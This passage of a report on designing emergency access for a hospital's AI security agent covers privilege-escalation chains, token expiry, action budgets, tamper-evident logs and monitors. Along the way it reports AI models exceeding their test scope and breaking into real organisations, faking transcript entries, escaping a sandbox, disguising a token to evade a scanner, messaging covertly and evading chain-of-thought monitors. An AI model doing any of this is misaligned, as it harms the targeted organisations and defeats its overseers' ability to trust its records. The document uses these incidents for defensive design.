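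*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ ∪ { *b* : some rule leads from *A* to *b*, and *A* ⊆ *S*ₙ }

The set is complete when a round adds nothing new. This eventually happens if the number of permissions is finite, because the set only grows.

Suppose the hospital activates only the Read level. The table leaves out the agent's everyday permissions, which don't affect the result.

| Round | What the agent can newly do | Why |
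|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read every log | The Read level allows it |
| 1 | Sign in as a maintenance account | A faulty script writes that account's password into a log |
| 2 | Edit the membership of every staff group | Someone gave the maintenance account this right during an old software upgrade and never removed it |
| 3 | Isolate any machine, disable any account, delete backups | Various staff groups have these rights, and the agent can add the account to them |
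| 4 | Nothing | The set is complete |

The lowest level is nearly unlimited in practice. It gives the agent more than the security team meant to allow at the highest level, since the Disable level doesn't mention backups. All three levels now have the same effective permissions.

The emergency levels would not stop the agent, because the system checks one request at a time. The Read level allows the agent to read the log. The later requests come from the maintenance account, whose ordinary rights cover them, so the system doesn't treat them as overrides. Brucker and Petritsch define strictness by whole sequences of actions, so a comparison that fully followed their definition would have to include this route from the log to the maintenance account. It could do so only if someone had recorded in the system that the log contained the password.

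A rule denying access could also fail, depending on its wording. If it forbids only the agent to delete backups, it doesn't apply to a request from the maintenance account. A rule that forbids every account to delete backups would apply, but the hospital would then need another way to remove old ones. For the most damaging actions, it is safer to base the rule on what needs protection than on the agent.

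Removing the password from the log would break the chain after round 0, but the same password may appear in a configuration file or an old email. Taking away the maintenance account's right to edit groups would be better, because it closes every route to the groups through that account. The agent could still reach the account and its other permissions, so the security team would have to work out the set again. They should repeat this for each level whenever groups or accounts change.

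A nurse with the same access could in principle do the same, but she would probably never notice the password, and she has patients to look after. An AI agent can search thousands of log entries in minutes. If its task is to stop the ransomware and the maintenance account can isolate machines, using that account may look like a sensible next step.

The calculation can also give a false sense of security. It includes only the rules the hospital knows about, so the true set may be larger. Some rules also depend on skill, since a software flaw may give control of a server only to an agent that can exploit it. The same list of permissions can therefore give a newer model wider access. If several agents work together, the hospital should combine their permissions before it starts the calculation, because one agent could find a password that another can use.

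### When tests reached real organisations

The scope an operator intends can also differ from the scope the system enforces. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic began looking for such cases in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, four of them involving the same organisation.

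The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

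Claude was therefore meant to work within a fictional network, but it could also reach the internet. Anthropic wrote that Claude acted on the "false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". An agent in a hospital could easily make the same mistake. If its emergency credential works on a machine in another building, it may conclude that the machine is part of the job.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. It affected 15 real systems and gained access to a company it had never meant to target. An internal research model stopped once it concluded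 that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Its later findings make that harder to accept as the whole explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the company also identified two recurring problems in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude discounted evidence that it was on the live internet, and the other was a reckless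 willingness to risk harm to complete a task. METR, an independent research organisation, is investigating. It published a report on Anthropic in November 2026, but that report covers a different subject, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Correct information about the target might not have stopped every model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attempted attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos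 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs.

In all of these tests the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic normally adds to released products. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in the three incidents it reported in July. These models were also told to break into something, whereas a hospital's agent would have a defensive task. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a hospital's agent would exceed its scope, but better evidence that telling a model to stay within a scope doesn't enforce that scope, and that an organisation with considerable expertise can be wrong about what its own test systems allow. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

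Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. It also says checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. The hospital should both tell the agent exactly which wards the Isolate level covers and configure the network equipment to refuse isolation requests for any others.

It should then test each level by using the agent's account and network connection to try an action that the level should block. With the Isolate level active, for example, the security team could try to isolate a spare computer in another building. If the computer drops off the network, the level allows more than described, and the team can correct it before an emergency.

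## Making emergency access expire

A level that passes this test is still dangerous if it stays active after the attack. The usual safeguard is an expiry time. If the duty manager activates the Isolate level at 03:00 for one hour, the agent's permission ends at 04:00 even if everyone forgets to revoke it. An expiry time protects well against forgetfulness and stolen credentials, but less well against an agent that can do a great deal in an hour.

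### How a time-limited credential works

Most time-limited credentials are tokens, short pieces of data that a program presents with each request. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft, describe what a token must contain and how long it should last. For the hospital's agent, a token would work as follows:

1. The hospital's login service checks the agent's identity and issues a token. The token names the issuer, the agent and the system that should accept it, and gives the time of issue, the period of validity and a unique identifier.
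2. The login service signs all of this with a secret key. If someone changes the expiry from 04:00 to 05:00, the signature no longer matches.
3. The agent sends the token to the network equipment along with a request to isolate a computer.
4. The equipment checks the signature, the intended recipient and the time, and refuses the request if any of them is wrong.
5. When the token lapses, the agent can exchange a longer-lived "refresh token" for a new one, unless the login service refuses.

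Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that tokens last no more than one hour, which is also Microsoft's default. For high-risk applications, they suggest single-use or very short-lived tokens. IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2024), a draft standard for tokens that cover one transaction, gives five minutes as an example lifetime.

These lifetimes limit each token, but renewal can keep the access going much longer. For an emergency grant to end at 04:00, the login service also has to stop renewing tokens then. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that some organisations make the user sign in again for sensitive processes instead of allowing renewal. This is an obstacle for a person, who has to be at the keyboard, but an agent that holds its own login can sign in again in a fraction of a second.

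### Cancelling a token early

Whether the hospital can cancel a token before it expires depends on which system checks it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In one, the token is a reference number that the receiving system checks with the login service on every request, so requests fail once the login service cancels the token. In the other, the token contains everything the receiving system needs, so that system doesn't check with the login service, and a cancelled token can keep working until it expires.

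Local checking is faster and still works when the login service is down, which could be valuable during a ransomware attack. But a cancelled token may keep working until it expires. Microsoft warns that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, can take up to an hour to respond after an administrator deletes a user's account.

Microsoft tried to shrink this gap by shortening token lifetimes, but found that this made its services less reliable and still left risks. It now uses continuous access evaluation, in which the login service notifies other services when, for example, an administrator disables an account. Those services can then refuse a token that has not yet expired. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that delays can reach 15 minutes. With this system in place, it lets some tokens last up to 28 hours.

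Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which accompanies a white paper from the security firm ERNW, reports an independent test in which only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services the testers could check supported continuous evaluation. Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, and Intune, which manages an organisation's devices, showed no sign of support. Other companies have no public way to add continuous evaluation to their own products, so the hospital's network equipment probably wouldn't benefit.

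Where the feature worked, SharePoint and Teams usually refused a cancelled token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. Rules about network location took effect immediately in every measurement. The testers made only three measurements of each combination, so the figures are rough. They also found that the program requesting a token chooses whether to ask for the cancellable kind, so a thief with a stolen refresh token, or an agent that writes its own requests, could ask for the ordinary kind.

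If the hospital activates the Isolate level by adding the agent to a group, removing the agent from that group at 04:00 may not end its access immediately. Microsoft says that changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect in some services, so administrators who can't wait also have to revoke the user's sessions.

### How long a misused token stays useful

The exposure, *E*, is the time for which someone can misuse a token:

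*E* = min(*T*, *D* + *R*)

*T* is the time left on the token when the misuse begins, *D* is the time the hospital takes to detect the misuse, and *R* is the time it takes to revoke the token. The misuse ends when the token expires or the revocation takes effect, whichever comes first.

Suppose an attacker copies the agent's token at the moment of issue. The token lasts an hour, the security team notices after 20 minutes, and revocation takes five. The exposure is the smaller of 60 and 25 minutes, which is 25. With other tokens and a slower security team, it changes as follows:

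| Token | *T* | *D* | *R* | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, revocable | 60 min | 20 min | 5 min | 25 min |
| One hour, not revocable | 60 min | 20 min | Never | 60 min |
| 28 hours, revocable | 1,680 min | 20 min | 5 min | 25 min |
| 28 hours, revocable, noticed after eight hours | 1,680 min | 480 min | 5 min | 485 min |
| Five minutes, not revocable | 5 min | 20 min | Never | 5 min |

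Microsoft says its longer tokens make applications more stable without affecting security. The third row supports this, but the fourth shows that the claim holds only if somebody notices the misuse quickly. *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026) cites an IBM report which found that breaches involving stolen credentials take about 246 days to contain. IBM sells tools for temporary access, so it has an interest in the problem. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, a token's lifetime would matter far more than the speed of revocation.

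*T* also has to include renewals. If the attacker copies both the ordinary token and the refresh token, *T* runs until the login service stops renewing the ordinary token.

### What expiry leaves behind

Expiry ends the agent's permission, but what the agent set up with that permission can remain. During its hour, the agent might reasonably create a scheduled job that checks every ten minutes whether the infected computers are still isolated, and give the job its own account so that it doesn't stop when the hour ends. The agent's token expires at 04:00, but the job keeps running, and a month later the account still works.

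An intruder would do the same thing deliberately. In the theft at Microsoft that Bistolfi and colleagues describe, the attackers created new applications, which could have outlasted the login they first used. New passwords, access keys, group memberships, firewall rules and any existing password that the agent read in a log can also outlast the original login.

Badman and Kosinski list three ways a system can end temporary access: removing the extra rights, changing the credentials or destroying the temporary account. Destroying the account is the most thorough because the account is no longer there for an attacker to find, but any other accounts it created may remain.

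The hospital therefore needs a technical clean-up, which could go as follows:

1. Before anyone activates a level, software saves a list of all accounts, keys, group memberships, scheduled jobs and access rules.
2. When the grant ends, the security team cancels the agent's tokens, including refresh tokens, and closes its open sessions. This has to come first, or the agent could recreate what the team removes.
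3. Software compares the current state with the saved list. The team disables anything new unless a named person decides to keep it. Disabling is safer than deleting, because a ward may have come to depend on it.
4. The team changes every password and key that the agent could have read. If the agent could have read a key that signs tokens, Galluzzo and Regenscheid's guidance is to withdraw the key so that other systems stop trusting it, then destroy every copy, including backups.
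5. The comparison runs again a day later, in case a job that the team missed has created another account.

The comparison will also pick up changes that human administrators made during the attack. Labelling every change with the grant that allowed it would help separate their changes from the agent's. But labels alone aren't enough, because an account the agent created could create a second account with no label.

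The agent shouldn't do the clean-up, even though it may know best what it changed. It would need to keep its powers for longer, and it could again overlook anything it missed the first time.

### How much an agent can do in an hour

A clinician who breaks the glass for an hour might open 20 records. If the hospital runs 50 copies of its agent and each takes 30 actions a minute, together they would take 90,000 actions in that hour. To limit them to 20 actions in total, the hospital would have to end their access after 0.8 seconds, before most copies had finished their first action.

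These figures are invented, and most of the 90,000 actions would probably be harmless, such as reading a log. But if the copies did nothing except isolate machines, they could take a hospital's 3,000 computers off the network in two minutes.

Revocation that seems fast for a person can also be slow for an agent. At the same rate, the copies could take 22,500 actions during the 15-minute delay that Microsoft warns of, and 7,500 during the life of a five-minute token. Even if revocation took only ten seconds, they could take 250.

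A time limit can also be too strict. If the agent has access for an hour and spends 40 minutes waiting for the duty manager to ring the wards, it has only 20 minutes left to act. The hospital should keep the expiry time as a backstop, but it also needs limits on how much the agent can do before then.

### Action budgets

An action budget allows a fixed number of actions, however long they take. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a detailed version for AI agents that spend cryptocurrency on a person's behalf. An owner can set daily, weekly and monthly spending limits. A component that the agent can't alter checks each payment against what remains of these limits and reserves the money in the same step.

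AESP checks the budget and deducts the payment in one step. Otherwise, if two requests arrived together when the budget had room for only one, the system could check both before deducting either and approve both. AESP also doesn't return the money to the budget once a signed payment has left the component, because the agent could still send the payment.

The rules for sub-agents (agents that work under another agent) require the owner to sign for each new one. A sub-agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and whatever it spends also counts against the parent. If the 50 copies were set up as sub-agents, their total spending could not exceed the top agent's limit.

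The hospital could adopt this by having all copies of its agent share a budget of, say, 40 isolations. The budget should count affected machines rather than commands, since one command to a network switch could disconnect a whole floor. The Isolate level would still determine which machines the agent can reach.

A budget alone doesn't slow the agent down. Wang acknowledges that a burst of payments could use up a day's remaining budget within seconds. The hospital could add a maximum rate. If *B* is the budget and *r* is the number of machines the agents may isolate per minute, the number they can wrongly isolate is at most:

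min(*B*, *r* × *E*)

With a budget of 40, a rate of four a minute and an exposure of five minutes, the agents could wrongly isolate at most 20 machines. At that rate, they would also need ten minutes to isolate 40 infected machines, while the ransomware keeps spreading. A reasonable compromise would be to let playbooks tested by people run at full speed and apply the rate limit only to isolations that the agents choose on their own.

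AESP lets an action go ahead if any active policy allows it, so a hospital's generous policy left over from the last emergency would still permit actions that a strict new one doesn't. AESP also limits each currency separately. If a hospital similarly set separate budgets for isolating machines and disabling accounts, it would have no cap on the total disruption unless it added one.

There is little evidence yet of how well AESP works. Wang reports 208 software tests and plans an evaluation with 1,500 artificial requests, but leaves the results to a later report. The budget fails if the agent can reach the signing keys by another route, much as the broker fails if an old administrator password still works.

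### Limits on credentials, reversibility and renewal

The hospital can reduce the clean-up by forbidding the agent to create anything that grants access, including accounts, keys, scheduled jobs and applications. An agent isolating infected computers rarely needs to create any of these. If it needs a job to monitor the isolated machines, a person can set one up on request.

The hospital can also restrict the agent to reversible actions, so that it could isolate a computer but not delete a backup. However, reversing an action doesn't always reverse its consequences. If a nurse missed an urgent test result because her computer was offline, reconnecting it an hour later won't help the patient. So the hospital should also consider how much harm an action could do before someone reverses it.

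A person should have to approve any renewal. In AESP, the owner has to confirm any extension of a policy's expiry, and has to use a fingerprint or face scan to raise a spending limit. The agent can request these changes but can't approve them.

AESP does not yet limit how often an agent can request review, and Wang warns that an adversary could trigger 50 requests in half an hour until the owner starts approving them without looking. The hospital could allow two renewals a night and require a second person to approve any more. Each request should show what the agent did with its last budget. If staff have already reconnected nine of the 40 machines because nothing was wrong with them, the duty manager has a good reason to refuse.

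### The emergency freeze

AESP includes an "emergency freeze" for when something has clearly gone wrong. The owner can freeze any agent at any time, and the system then immediately rejects all the agent's pending review requests and blocks any new action. The freeze stays in place after a restart, and only the owner can lift it.

The freeze does not recall payments the agent has already signed and released, or allowances it has already granted to others. Similarly, freezing the agent in the hospital would leave isolated machines offline and any account the agent had created active. The team would still have to reconnect the machines and clean up.

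If every action has to go through the broker, a freeze can bring *R* close to zero. It doesn't reduce *D*, because someone still has to notice that the agent is making mistakes. The hospital could have the broker freeze the agent automatically when, for example, ward staff report three wrongly isolated computers within ten minutes.

Without a broker, the hospital might try to freeze the agent by disabling its account, but this can be slow to undo. When an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, Microsoft says SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change and Exchange takes 35 to 40. A similar delay in the systems that the agent uses for defence would stop it from promptly resuming its work after a mistaken freeze. Attackers would also like to freeze the agent. AESP's protections fail if an attacker controls the owner's phone, so the hospital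 should guard the duty manager's device as carefully as the credentials in the safes.

### When permission lapses halfway through a repair

If the limits are strict, though, the agent may lose its permission in the middle of a job. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that programs must be ready for a token to stop working at any time. An email program can ask the user to sign in again. But an agent that loses its permission after deleting the pharmacy's old firewall rules and before writing the new ones may leave the pharmacy unable to receive prescriptions.

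Automatically undoing unfinished work would solve that problem but cause another. If the agent's permission lapsed after it had isolated 25 of a ward's 40 infected computers, undoing the work would reconnect all 25. Restoring the old rules is the safe result for the firewall, but the ward's 25 computers should stay isolated. Each playbook should therefore specify what happens if it stops early.

The hospital can also make such interruptions less likely and less harmful:

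- Before a playbook starts, the broker checks that enough time and budget remain for the whole playbook and for reversing it, and reserves both.
- The playbook prepares new firewall rules alongside the old ones and switches between them in a single step.
- The firewall restores its previous rules by itself unless it receives confirmation within ten minutes that the new ones work. This protects the pharmacy even if the change cuts the firewall off from the broker.
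- Expiry blocks new playbooks but lets the broker finish the step in progress. The agent can't add steps or change them.

A freeze needs a different rule from an ordinary expiry, because the duty manager may have frozen the agent to stop its current playbook from doing further harm. The freeze should stop the playbook at once, and the broker should carry out the playbook's early-stop instructions.

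However the permission ends, the broker should send the duty manager a list of unfinished tasks. If the list shows 15 infected computers on the ward still connected, she can send someone to unplug their network cables.

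## Recording what is done under emergency access

The broker can send the duty manager a list of unfinished tasks only if it has kept a record of the finished ones. The hospital also needs that record the next day to check whether the emergency was real and whether the agent stayed within its permission. Health care already has detailed rules for such records, but they were written for a clinician at a keyboard.

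### What a log entry should contain

HIPAA's audit controls standard in the Code of Federal Regulations requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic patient information. The standard doesn't list what to record, but storing logs is not enough to meet it, because someone or something also has to examine them.

The *Standard Specification for Audit and Disclosure Logs*, from the standards organisation ASTM, calls for automatic, time-stamped logs that show who used a record, when and from where, and what they did. Viewing a record without changing it counts as an action. The logs cover both authorised and unauthorised activity, and anyone who opens a log must leave a record of doing so. Hospitals must keep these logs for as long as they keep the patient's record, and for at least ten years.

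ASTM's public description of the standard mentions neither overrides nor reasons, and an emergency log needs both. Without a field for the override, a reviewer can't tell emergency access from ordinary access. The stated reason gives the reviewer something to check, even though hospital staff often fill it in carelessly. For a doctor reading a genetic report and an agent isolating a computer, the entries might look like this:

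| Field | The doctor | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff number 4127 | Copy 7, working on a task from copy 1 |
| When | 14:06:31 | 03:05:12 |
| Where from | A computer in the heart clinic | The server that runs copy 7 |
| Action | Viewed, changed nothing | Isolated from the network |
| Record or machine | Genetic report of patient 88301 | Pharmacy computer 14 |
| Override | Break-glass for genetic reports | Isolate level, which the duty manager activated at 03:00 |
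| Stated reason | "I requested this test" | The numbers of two alerts about changed files |
| Result | The report opened | The computer went offline |

The log should include refused requests too. An agent that isolates one computer after 40 refusals may have been testing the limits of its permissions, and a log of only successful actions would not show that.

### Protecting the log from the party it records

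Anyone who misuses an emergency permission may also want to remove the evidence. The simplest protection is to keep the log on a separate system where the agent's credentials don't work. The hospital would also have to deny the sealed account access to the log server and give the server a different administrator.

The log server can also use append-only storage, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. This protects the log from the agent and most staff, though whoever administers the storage may be able to turn the restriction off.

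Hash chaining makes tampering visible if someone gets past both protections. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces codes usually written as 64 characters. The four-character codes below are invented.

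Suppose the log has three entries. The logging system chains them as follows:

1. It joins a fixed starting value, 0000, to the text of entry 1 and computes the hash of the two together, which is a41c.
2. It joins a41c to the text of entry 2 and gets 7be0.
3. It joins 7be0 to the text of entry 3 and gets d253.
4. It sends d253 to a system outside the hospital, such as one that the hospital's auditor runs.

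In symbols, *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is the text of entry *n*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two texts end to end.

An intruder then rewrites entry 2 so that the agent seems to have read a log when it actually isolated a computer. To make the chain consistent again, he has to recompute every hash from that point on:

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
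|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:02, copy 7 read the log of pharmacy computer 14 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | 03:05, copy 7 isolated pharmacy computer 14 | 7be0 | 19f6 |
| 3 | 03:09, copy 7 isolated pharmacy computer 15 | d253 | c8a7 |

The new chain is consistent, but it ends in c8a7 and the auditor has d253. Deleting entry 3 doesn't work either, because the chain would then end in 7be0.

If the last hash matches the auditor's copy, the hospital has very strong evidence that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the three entries since it sent that hash. The match doesn't protect later entries. If 50 copies of the agent each take 30 actions a minute and the hospital sends a hash once a minute, an intruder who controls the log server could rewrite up to 1,500 entries before the next hash goes out. The chain also can't restore what the intruder removed, so the hospital needs a second copy of the log.

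A more basic limit is that the chain can't show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it.

### When the entries are false from the start

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents wanted to tamper with those transcripts. The agents mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would check the transcripts for cheating.

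Some agents found that they could edit log files inside their own test environments. They correctly concluded that this wouldn't achieve much, because the authoritative record was kept in a separate system.

Other agents got around the separation by interfering with the software that carried out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained such faked actions. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they note that more skilful fakes would have been harder to find.

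OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless its monitors use a different record.

Hash chaining would not have helped here, because it would have preserved the false entries. The hospital should also record each action where it takes effect. If the agent's transcript shows it reading a log at 03:05, but the network switch shows that its credential was used to take a computer offline at the same moment, something is wrong with one of the two records. To fake both, the agent would also have to control the switch.

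### Alerts that someone has to answer

An emergency procedure needs both logs, which people read later, and alerts, which require someone to respond immediately. Without alerts, an attack on a hospital may go uninterrupted even if the logs record it well.

An alert can also reach the right people without stopping the activity it reports. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff correctly traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents continued until their activity knocked out an internal service a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this alert among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

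OpenAI has since changed what its staff must do when an alert arrives. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would probably have changed the decision on 27 June, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

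The hospital couldn't adopt the same rule unchanged. A cybersecurity test can wait until morning, but pausing a defensive agent during a ransomware attack may let the infection spread. Half an hour is also far too long for agents that can take 1,500 actions a minute. It would be safer to pause the agents automatically and then ask the duty manager, while the broker finishes any isolation already in progress.

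The hospital also has to keep alerts rare enough for her to answer. It would be worth waking her when someone activates a level, when the agent receives several refusals in a row, or when the log stops receiving entries. The other entries can wait for the review.

### Actions are easier to record than a person's

Hospital logs give a fairly limited picture of what clinicians do. Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, explain that a log can overstate a doctor's activity if she leaves a record open while she sees a patient, and understate it if she has several windows open at once. They recommend checking the logs against direct observation. A log also can't show whether a doctor read the page on her screen or what she later told a colleague.

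An AI agent acts on the hospital's systems only through tool calls, so software can record every command, the exact text returned and everything the agent had read beforehand. A reviewer could see, for example, that the agent isolated a computer just after reading a particular alert, and check whether the alert was genuine.

Such records often have gaps. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had been reset. The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped but had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. A command can also start a program that keeps running in the background, and the transcript doesn't show everything the program does later, which is another reason to keep records on the network equipment.

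A log of everything the agent read can be dangerous because it contains patient records and perhaps passwords, such as the one for the maintenance account. The logging system should remove passwords and keys before it saves an entry, and the agent shouldn't be able to read the emergency log.

### Which copy did it

HIPAA requires a unique identifier for each user so that a hospital can track who did what. If fifty copies of an agent shared one account, every entry would show the same name, and the hospital couldn't tell which copy had acted.

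Many of the agents in OpenAI's research environment shared, by design, one credential for the internal service where they got software packages. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work only after agents had compromised the service. Some agents had used the service as an unauthorised message board, and during the July incident about 1,200 of them exchanged messages there under names they chose themselves.

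Those names confused Wijk and colleagues, who at first thought one that appeared in the messages was a phase of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Two agents had similar names because they had the same task. The investigators could still trace most messages, but only because they had the transcripts and could search them for the action that had posted each one.

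The agents also handed work to each other. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with that coordinator. A log of who ran each command would have identified the agents at the end of each chain but not the coordinator that started it.

The hospital's login service should therefore give every copy its own identifier and credential, and the log should show which person or agent assigned the task. If copy 1 misread an alert and told ten other copies to isolate their wards, the reviewer would need this record to trace the isolations to that one mistake. Recording the server as well helps detect a copy that has passed its credential to another.

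Even this would not cover an agent that obtains a different account. If copy 7 signed in with the maintenance account's password, later entries would show only the maintenance account. Someone could still make the connection by comparing the times and servers and noticing that the account became active on copy 7's server moments after copy 7 read the password.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

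The same action can be a mistake, a reasonable decision or an attempt to get around a rule. A reviewer can ask a clinician why she acted as she did. To learn why an AI agent acted, developers have relied heavily on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts.

An agent fills in the reason field of an override form for whoever will check it, but writes its chain of thought to work out what to do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect the chain of thought to be informative. Training doesn't penalise the model for what it writes there, so the model has little incentive to hide anything. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the chain of thought should contain some of the thinking that led to the action.

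OpenAI tested this with 13 evaluations. In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the chain of thought predicted the model's behavior substantially better than one that saw only its actions and final answers. The chain of thought revealed much less in a test of whether the model was trying to please the user. OpenAI warned at the time that the method might be fragile, as several of its researchers had in a paper they co-wrote earlier in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

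The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence for the method. Agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents didn't seem interested in manipulating their reasoning. OpenAI says the models' reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive. A reviewer who read only the recorded actions might have believed a fake that the agents openly discussed in their reasoning.

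In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this evidence had become less dependable in GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and evaded OpenAI's monitors in some tests. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what Astra can do rather than what it normally does.

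OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the flags came partly from monitors that read its reasoning, the number could have fallen partly because that reasoning revealed less. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

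Some outside experts worry more about later models. They fear that other companies will copy and extend a technique used in Astra's architecture until people can't read a model's reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026).

The hospital should still keep the agent's reasoning if it can get it. It may not be able to, since OpenAI, for commercial reasons, let Wijk and colleagues publish only thirty direct quotations. The reasoning is more useful for incriminating an agent than for clearing it. A reviewer should take it seriously if an agent writes that it is about to get around a restriction. Reasoning that mentions only protecting patients is much less informative, and the reviewer should compare it with the alerts and the agent's actions.

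The log should also include the instructions the agent received, because they may explain behaviour that looks deliberate. IT Brief UK describes a case at OpenAI in which an agent split a suspicious task into small steps so that none would look problematic. OpenAI found that the wording of its own prompt had encouraged this. Changing the prompt made such incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

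### Access that depends on live monitoring

OpenAI has also made a model's access conditional on a person or an automated system monitoring its work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that can work on a problem alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While a limited number of staff were using it, the model began to behave in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

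In one incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and published the results. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model disguised the token to get past it. The model explained this openly to the user and in its reasoning.

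OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

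It is important to review the whole sequence because each step can be acceptable by itself, as when the agent went from a log to the maintenance account. A monitor that checked those steps together could pause the agent before it reached the staff groups.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no figures. The model also didn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in each replay. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

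Some of the misses may have been more serious than "low severity" suggests. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, which did no harm because it timed out. On a hospital server, the same command could have interrupted patient care.

Monitoring also protects only the work it covers. OpenAI had monitored reasoning mostly in its internal coding work, and much less in research tests like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

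The hospital could make its emergency levels conditional in the same way, so that the agent keeps the Isolate permission only while the monitor is running and receiving the log. An attacker could then stop the agent by disabling the monitor. The monitor therefore needs a second network connection, and the duty manager needs a way to run the tested playbooks without the agent. She also shouldn't be able to dismiss the monitor's pause with one click. The screen could show her the agent's last few actions and the rule it seems to be bypassing, and she could have to ring a member of the security team before the agent continues.

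## Reviewing emergency access afterwards

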